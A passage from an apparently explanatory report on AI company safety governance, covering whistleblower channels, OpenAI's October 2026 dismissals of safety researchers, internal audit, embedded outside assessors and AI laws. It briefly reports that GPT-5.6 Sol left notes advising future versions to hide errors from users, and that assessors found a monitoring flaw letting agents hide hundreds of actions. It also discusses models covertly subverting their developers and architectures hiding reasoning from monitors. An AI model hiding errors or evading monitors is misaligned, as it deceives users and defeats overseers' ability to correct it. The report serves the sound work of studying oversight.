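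The SSC also appears to have no staff of its own. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit works on overseeing the company, although the nonprofit has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. But the California agreement requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about the amount. The nonprofit's directors can therefore seek analysts for the committee if it lacks them, though most of these directors also sit on the company's board.

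People inside OpenAI see the SSC as a place to take a grievance. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni protested against their dismissal from the company's safety staff in October 2026, and they addressed the letter to the SSC and the SAG, among others. Three or four full-time analysts, with the right to read incident reports and question employees without going through management, would let the committee hear such concerns earlier. By Christiano's own standard, outsiders would need to see the approval contract, the number and length of the delays the committee has required, the size of its staff and any shares its members hold in OpenAI. The company could publish all of that without revealing anything about a model.

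## Protecting staff who object

Even if a company gives every reviewer the power to halt a release, they might never use it. If five people notice a Safeguards Report overstating its results, and each independently has a 30% chance of saying so, there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that all five stay silent. If a colleague's dismissal frightens them and cuts each person's chance of speaking up to 10%, the chance that all five stay silent rises to 59%. The real effect may be larger, because people are less likely to speak up when their colleagues say nothing.

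Staff also keep quiet when they expect to be ignored. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 House Democrats. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees had warned executives that the newest models were poorly monitored during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

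### Six places to take an objection

In the earlier example, a reviewer finds that a biology filter catches only 70% of attacks in Portuguese. Her line manager is the easiest person to tell, and telling the manager is also most useful to the company, because the manager can ask questions and have someone rerun the test that day. But she risks a worse appraisal or a reputation for being difficult, especially if the manager also has launch targets. And if the manager dismisses the problem, nobody else hears about it.

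A staff member who goes to the safety lead may damage her relationship with the manager she bypassed. The lead can compare her finding with others and may notice, for example, that another team found the same weakness in Indonesian.

An anonymous report should protect the name of an employee who objects. OpenAI has had an anonymous "Integrity Line" since April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company's Compliance team runs the line and can exchange messages with the employee, but cannot see the metadata that would identify her. But the details of a report may identify her, as with near-miss reports in a small team, and if she leaves them out, the company learns less.

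OpenAI also promises less to people who report safety concerns than to those who report misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. The policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns, and Compliance may close one after concluding that the right people have already considered it. The policy lists failing to follow the *Preparedness Framework* as a safety concern and counts only intentional breaches of OpenAI's AI safety policies as misconduct, so a report of a missing weapons test may have no deadline for a response.

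When a reviewer reports to a board committee, the directors learn what management missed or chose not to pass on. The report is in effect a complaint about executives, so the reviewer's prospects may depend on whether the directors keep her name from those executives. At OpenAI, Compliance decides whether a concern goes to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and the policy gives staff no direct route. A company could provide one by publishing an address for the committee's chair.

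Staff may also go to a regulator without telling OpenAI first. The law usually protects them best when they do this, but colleagues may guess who made the report, and a future employer may hold it against them. The company may not learn of the problem until an investigator writes to it, perhaps after the launch.

Going public carries the greatest risk. The reviewer could lose her job, face a claim for breach of confidence and struggle to find work elsewhere. If she publishes the details of a weak filter, rivals and people who want to exploit it learn about it at the same time as the company, which could cause the harm she wants to prevent. She can reduce that danger by saying the company ignored a serious test result without saying which one.

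### How often reporters suffer retaliation

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person claimed to have lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. The sample contains only cases that became public, so it leaves out any in which a manager thanked the employee and quietly fixed the problem.

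In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's surveys of US employees, 44% of those who had reported misconduct said in 2017 that they had suffered retaliation, and 79% said so in 2020. Employers are unlikely to have become so much worse in three years, and respondents may count anything from being snubbed to being fired as retaliation. The surveys suggest that retaliation is common, but they don't establish a reliable rate.

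There is better evidence that reporting helps companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies that used the same hotline provider. Companies with more reports than expected tended to have fewer problems later. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

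The study cannot show that the reports caused the improvement, since a company where people feel safe to report is probably better run in other ways. Lawsuits are also a poor proxy for the rare disasters that concern a release-review team. But the result suggests executives are wrong to treat a busy hotline as a sign of a bad company.

### The 2024 dispute over exit terms

For a time, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign in 2024, putting nearly $2 million at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After press coverage that May, OpenAI dropped the terms from its standard exit papers, released most former employees from them and said it would not take back vested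 shares.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop penalising criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and for protection for staff who went public after other channels had failed.

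Companies have adopted some of this. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that OpenAI published its reporting policy after the exit-terms dispute, and considers the policy the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier developer. In the same undated comparison, AIWI found that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs. But OpenAI's policy still has no route to an independent expert organisation, and doesn't specify what staff may discuss with one.

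Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. The company promised to protect them from retaliation and to let them take complaints about the officer to a director. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic has since published a separate policy on reporting breaches.

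Other companies should copy the practice of sending complaints about the officer to a director. But a channel for reporting breaches works only if the framework makes specific commitments. A reviewer cannot easily show that her company failed to act "as appropriate", and she may have no breach to report if the framework doesn't cover a new danger.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases and campaigned for slower development. Balesni worked on alignment tests and on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Many models write out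 their reasoning before answering, and monitors depend on reading it.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, traces the events to a 1 September report in The Information that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began looking for a leak. Its security team questioned several employees and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones, it found that chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to delete themselves. Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, and METR had hired him to help with its investigation. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers in separate meetings at the same hour.

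The researchers say they heard different reasons and never received a written explanation:

- Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
- Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
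- Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake within minutes.

In their 8 October letter, Korbak and colleagues denied leaking to The Information and argued that the article had damaged their own work. They wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the Hugging Face investigation. They also warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety groups.

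OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also agreed with the letter about outside assessors and monitoring. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

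OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters. Nobody can now read the deleted messages, which could have supported either side.

OpenAI's account is plausible. Its January 2026 policy lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct, so Korbak and Balesni may have broken a written rule even if they revealed no secrets. A company also has good reasons not to discuss personnel matters or describe a secret to prove that someone leaked it. But the researchers have grounds for suspicion, since three people who wanted more outside scrutiny lost their jobs on the same day for reasons that nobody would put in writing. Both accounts could be partly right, because an employer can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. It would help to know how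 many other employees used Signal for work in the same way and kept their jobs.

No public finding has settled why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. In a letter dated 29 October, House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, but no reply has become public, and neither has any lawsuit by the researchers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, blaming the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A judgment about the attack would not by itself establish why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

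### A written rule for talking to outside evaluators

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In both disputes, the employees believed they were consulting experts in the normal way, but their employer saw it as a breach of trust.

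Companies need to keep some secrets, because the design of a frontier model may be worth billions of dollars and a leak could help a less careful developer catch up. But an evaluator who hears only from approved spokespeople will miss most of what worries the staff. Anthropic partly addressed this problem in October 2026, when it gave METR staff access to its internal systems and told employees to share information with them except in listed categories, such as model architectures. Employees therefore don't need permission for each conversation on other subjects.

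A fuller rule would cover at least the following:

1. The names of the approved evaluators, and the categories of information that staff must not share with them.
2. An approved channel that keeps messages for a fixed period. A record protects the company from leaks and the employee from false accusations.
3. A named person who answers doubtful cases in writing within one working day. Staff who follow the answer are safe from discipline, even if the company later decides that it was wrong.
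4. A promise not to punish an honest mistake that the employee reports promptly, such as opening the wrong email.
5. Written reasons for any dismissal under the rule, and a review by the board committee before it takes effect if the person has raised a safety concern in the past year. The company can suspend access to sensitive systems in the meantime.
6. A statement that nothing in the rule limits reports to the authorities.

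The fifth item will slow some justified dismissals, and an employee who expects to lose her job could raise a concern to gain protection. The committee can deal with that by deciding quickly, because it only needs to check that the evidence supports the stated reason for dismissal.

Excluded categories are harder to get right, because the technology being kept secret may be what is dangerous. The three researchers feared that new architectures would hide models' reasoning, and Anthropic's exception keeps that kind of subject from METR. One solution is to let staff describe a design's effects without explaining the design itself. For example, an employee could tell an evaluator that monitors now catch 60% of planted misbehaviour instead of 90%. If that isn't enough, a few evaluators could examine the design on the company's premises under stricter terms.

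Employees must also be able to speak to the evaluator in confidence. Under OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with the evaluator Apollo Research, assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not pre-approved, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but not an employee who is afraid to let her managers know she wants to talk.

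### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It is narrower than the EU rules and the bill before the US Congress.

| | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
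| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on AI, and failure to respond properly to a specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |

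SB 53 would protect the reviewer with the Portuguese results if the danger was serious enough, but not a product engineer who noticed the same fault. A general California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to METR or a journalist. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the reporter every month and inform their directors every quarter.

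Retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody in her position could prove the real reason for their dismissal. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the staff it covers. Korbak, for example, believes that OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. If he could show that his internal warnings met the act's standard and contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

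The EU directive protects people who disclose a breach publicly if they have already reported it and nobody took appropriate action in time. It also protects them if the public is in imminent danger, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. They must have reason to believe that someone has broken the law. That requirement is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring one may itself be a breach.

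Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). A separate House proposal would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's, with federal rules (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Safety staff in California could lose rights they have now unless the federal rules protected whistleblowers at least as well. A company can avoid depending on Congress by writing SB 53's protections into its employment contracts and extending them to contractors and to staff outside the safety team.

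## Adding checks from internal audit, outside assessors and the law

A reporting channel helps only if someone notices a problem and reports it. Internal auditors, outside assessors and regulators can look for problems without waiting for a complaint. They may catch what a review team has missed or would rather not admit. But they usually arrive late, see only part of the work, and know less about the models than the review team does.

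### What internal audit examines

Internal auditors, the third group in the three lines model, check whether staff followed the company's rules and whether those rules would work if everyone followed them. They don't decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release.

OpenAI expects staff to pause work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An auditor could pick 30 of the past quarter's alerts at random and check how long staff took to clear each one or pause work. If staff had mishandled one alert in ten, the auditor would have a 96% chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.9³⁰). If they had mishandled one in a hundred, the chance would be only 26%. Because sampling can easily miss rare lapses, it makes sense to examine all of the most serious alerts and sample the rest.

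The head of internal audit reports to the board because some audits concern the chief executive. If an auditor who works for the chief executive discovers that the chief executive approved two releases before the Safeguards Report was finished, the board may never learn of it. Reporting directly to the board also gives directors information that executives did not select, which matters for a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose part-time members appear to have no staff.

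*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for AI companies. It sorts possible audits into three levels.

| Level | What auditors examine | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reflect the model's real behaviour and filters hold up under attack | Deals with the source of the danger | Results go out of date fastest, and the work is expensive |
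| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, protection of the weights, response to incidents | Tests the controls in live use | Cannot establish how dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Who decides, how disputes reach the board, whether the company keeps its published commitments | Cheap, and results last longest | Can find good procedures while the technical controls are failing |

The last weakness is serious. An auditor who read only Equifax's policies in 2017 would have passed the credit agency, because it had risk registers and incident policies on file. But it had not patched a known flaw, which intruders then exploited.

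Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the levels. A developer that can afford only a few auditors should probably start with systems and governance, because evaluators and outside laboratories already test the models. Few people outside the management chain check whether the release process works.

### Staffing, timing and access

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the auditing, or appoint a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. Gomez and colleagues think the mixed arrangement gives the best balance. The permanent staff know the company and can see its most sensitive material, while the specialists add technical skill and some credibility. A company can also change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

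Hiring auditors from the safety team solves the shortage of expertise, but a former evaluator might then audit a test she designed. A waiting period before she can audit her old work would help. Auditors also need the same protection as reviewers from pay tied to launches.

Auditors in most industries look at high-risk areas about once a year. That schedule may suit the procedure for taking disputes to the board, which seldom changes, but not the tests of a frontier model. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would examine the tests for about one release in three. Threats can change just as fast. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its models. By November, it was describing a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work.

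Even a quick audit ordered after an incident takes six to eight weeks, and some testers of OpenAI's o3 had less than a week to test the model. An internal audit can therefore improve the process for the next model, but will rarely catch a fault in the one about to launch. Software that checks logs continuously would be faster, but it would also need to be audited.

Organisation charts and written procedures show auditors how the company intends its controls to work. To learn whether the controls work in practice, auditors need interviews, incident records and system logs. Some checks of the model require access to weights or training data, which could cause great harm if they leaked. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitored, time-limited access in a closed room. If the company still refuses, the auditors should state which conclusions they could not reach.

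The proposal draws on banking and professional auditing standards rather than results from AI companies, and nobody has shown that it would prevent harm at one. Each audit would also take safety staff away from testing to give interviews and answer document requests. However independent the auditors are, they still work for the company, and the public normally doesn't see their reports or the directors' response.

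### From outside testing to embedded assessors

Outside evaluators are better placed to reassure the public. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given them early versions of its models before release, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception, long autonomous tasks and planning laboratory work. But developers usually brought these testers in when a model was almost ready to launch. The testers can see how a model behaves but often cannot find out why it behaves that way.

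TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* relays an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, a non-profit. A model that does well in a test of whether it lets people shut it down may have learned to accept shutdown in general, or its developer may have trained it on that test. An evaluator needs the training data to tell the difference. Other problems appear only during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users.

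An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to its internal systems and staff. OpenAI tried this from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors its agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. That is a lot for two people to find in three weeks, and it suggests that OpenAI's own staff had overlooked faults that a skilled newcomer could find.

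The terms were restrictive. The researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

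Time was even shorter in the separate investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Three outside researchers spent six days on site in total, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, who later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Even when a company grants wide access, an assessment can be weak if the assessors don't have time to read the material.

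### The September pledges and OpenAI's first phase

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations that study or test AI models.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
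|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with OpenAI choosing which staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Only one run, while a broader check of the monitors awaits agreement |
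| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's task is the most clearly defined. Its team will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims support one another. For example, finding no subversion during internal use would be weak evidence if the monitors were poor, because they could have missed attempts.

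OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. The intellectual property ground is broad enough to cover a new architecture that hides a model's reasoning.

Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details, including evidence for its conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the cuts affect those conclusions. Under a stricter rule, quoted by thezvi, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees' statements only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

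This is better than the summer pilot, whose evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had cut. But the company can still keep the most damaging evidence out of a report while the conclusion stays in, so readers have to trust Apollo. Before work begins, both sides could choose a neutral referee with security clearance to settle disputes over redactions. The referee could read the full text and publish one sentence on whether the cuts were justified.

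### How far the programme falls short

OpenAI says it gives its assessors access to some of the internal resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company calling this "deep access". Few outsiders have seen so much of a frontier developer's work, but this arrangement differs from what Altman pledged.

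In October, METR said assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. An employee can also read colleagues' messages and ask them what went wrong. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She believed that only two of the four could talk to employees. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

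The dismissed researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni saw the programme as a retreat. Balesni recalled that during his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had promised far more. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Short pilots are a reasonable way to learn how to protect secrets, and a careless start could discredit embedded assessments. This argument for short pilots will be less persuasive if the second phase has the same limits.

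The subject of the assessments may matter more than Slack. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. An assessor might conclude that the monitors work well without learning that an executive ignored their alerts. During a further eight weeks in early 2027, Transluce hopes to look at how test results influence release decisions. Until then, internal audit would be the natural way to fill the gap, if OpenAI gave the auditors enough independence.

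Goodfire has an additional conflict of interest. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI improve its models, which is useful but makes it more like a contractor than an independent assessor. The other three face a subtler pressure, since an evaluator who needs OpenAI's permission to return may soften a report without being asked. Multi-year contracts that OpenAI could end only for a stated breach would reduce this pressure.

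Anthropic has come closer to meeting its own pledge on conversations with staff. In October, it gave METR's staff access to its internal systems and told employees what they could share without asking, although TecnoAndroid described OpenAI as apparently the first company to act. METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, using interviews, written answers and a checklist of the report's assumptions. METR identified where the evidence was strong and where it was limited, but mostly relied on what Anthropic told it instead of inspecting the most sensitive evidence itself.

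Even an assessor with full access could not stop a launch, because the developer could read a damning report and release the model anyway. The company's rules could prevent this by treating an assessor's unresolved finding as a missing signature, so that only the board could approve the release.

### Boeing and the employees who certified its aircraft

Regulators also rely on company employees, and aviation shows how that can go wrong. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, which Boeing joined in 2009, a manufacturer's employees can approve designs and tests on the agency's behalf while remaining on the company's payroll.

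The arrangement uses employees who know the aircraft better than any visiting official, and it lets the FAA concentrate on what is new or dangerous. But the switch to this programme changed whom those employees answered to. The FAA had previously appointed individual engineers, who dealt directly with its specialists. Under the programme, Boeing selected them and its managers supervised them. When the company certified the 737 MAX, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

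Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without ensuring that everyone responsible at the FAA understood the change.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) investigated the certification and found that Boeing had not told the FAA about a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. In several other cases, employees with delegated authority did not alert the agency to possible safety problems. The committee also criticised FAA managers, who had sometimes overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. Outside oversight therefore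 failed both because the FAA's experts lacked some important facts and because their managers did not always support them.

Boeing had evidence of pressure on these employees about two years before the first crash. In a 2016 internal survey, which the committee got from a whistleblower, 39% of respondents had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show that pressure caused the mistakes over MCAS, and some respondents may have meant ordinary deadline stress. But these employees approve safety work on the government's behalf, so the government should know when this many are afraid to report pressure.

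Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee who receives delegated authority and assign its own specialists to advise them. These employees can contact the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with their work face civil penalties. Companies must disclose more about critical systems. The FAA cannot delegate some decisions until its staff have checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

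The law helped, but the conflict of interest remained. In February 2024, weeks after a panel blew off a MAX in flight, a group of experts set up under the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the programme had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that determine who is laid off in a downturn. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of Boeing that found people systematically failing to follow written procedures.

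AI reviewers are less protected than Boeing's certifiers were. No regulator has approved their appointment, they have no official duty to the public, and their technical standards are much less settled. If a law relies on their findings, it should at least prevent managers from having sole control over reviewers' pay and dismissal, and let reviewers speak to the regulator without permission. The regulator also needs its own experts, or nobody there will know which questions to ask.

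Regulators can sometimes rely on company staff. The FAA has delegated certification work for decades, during which flying became much safer, and no government could quickly hire enough people to repeat every test of a frontier model. Outsiders should examine whatever is new, which for an AI developer might mean the first model to cross a capability threshold or the first to use a design that weakens monitoring. Company reviewers could then handle later models of the same kind, with occasional outside checks.

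### What current rules require

The European Union has the most specific rules about internal teams. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply, and its safety and security chapter assigns four kinds of responsibility:

- A board committee or independent body oversees the management of serious risks.
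- Named executives, such as the heads of research or product, own the risks.
- A different senior person, such as a chief risk officer, supports and challenges them and must not run the business activities that create the risks.
- Somebody such as a head of internal audit provides assurance to the board that the process works.

The chapter also requires that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and that the company promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of such a culture include risk assessors having enough independence and anonymous surveys showing that employees feel able to raise concerns. Boeing's 2016 survey did not show that its employees felt this way.

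Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act binds companies either way. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A year later, the European Commission could begin imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine under these provisions is publicly known.

California's SB 53 takes a lighter approach than SB 1047, an earlier, vetoed bill that included a compulsory "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance*. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, its use of outside assessors, and how it considers risk when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not require any particular committee,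 budget or audit.

California's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025). Anthropic earned that much revenue about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. At that rate of revenue, the largest European fine would be about $1 billion.

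New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also relies on published frameworks, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits, which would let an outside party judge whether a developer follows its own framework. No audit under SB 315 has become public, so there is no evidence yet of how thorough they would be.

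The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers similar topics, but courts cannot enforce it. President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. A company that publicly breaks a commitment may face embarrassment, and possibly a claim that it misled its customers.

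| Rule | Main demand on internal teams | Is it binding? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Assess and reduce serious risks; the code adds named responsibilities, resources and assurance | The act is, the code is optional | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, including its governance | Yes | Since January 2026 |
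| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework, and report incidents quickly | Yes | From January 2027 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No | Signed September 2026 |

### The first attempts at enforcement

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High in cybersecurity, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute exposed a weakness in laws that hold companies liable for breaking their own promises. Companies can lower their legal risk by making those promises vague.

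California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 is the first by a state over cyberattacks by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading consumers about how safely it tested its models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also says the case rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither article mentions a claim under SB 53. The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely.

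Attorney General Rob Bonta described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major lab had identified. The court has not ruled yet. If the state wins, developers may have to justify their internal safety work under laws that long predate frontier AI and do not mention release reviews.

The suit could also change what reviewers write. The state issued an investigative subpoena in September, and Bonta's office complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, the Los Angeles Times reports. A lawyer who saw this might advise staff to discuss doubts by phone. That would protect the company in court, but it would damage the review because the next team would have no record of what worried the last one. A company can counter this by requiring written findings and treating a missing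 record as a breach of its rules.

### Stronger teams or more paperwork

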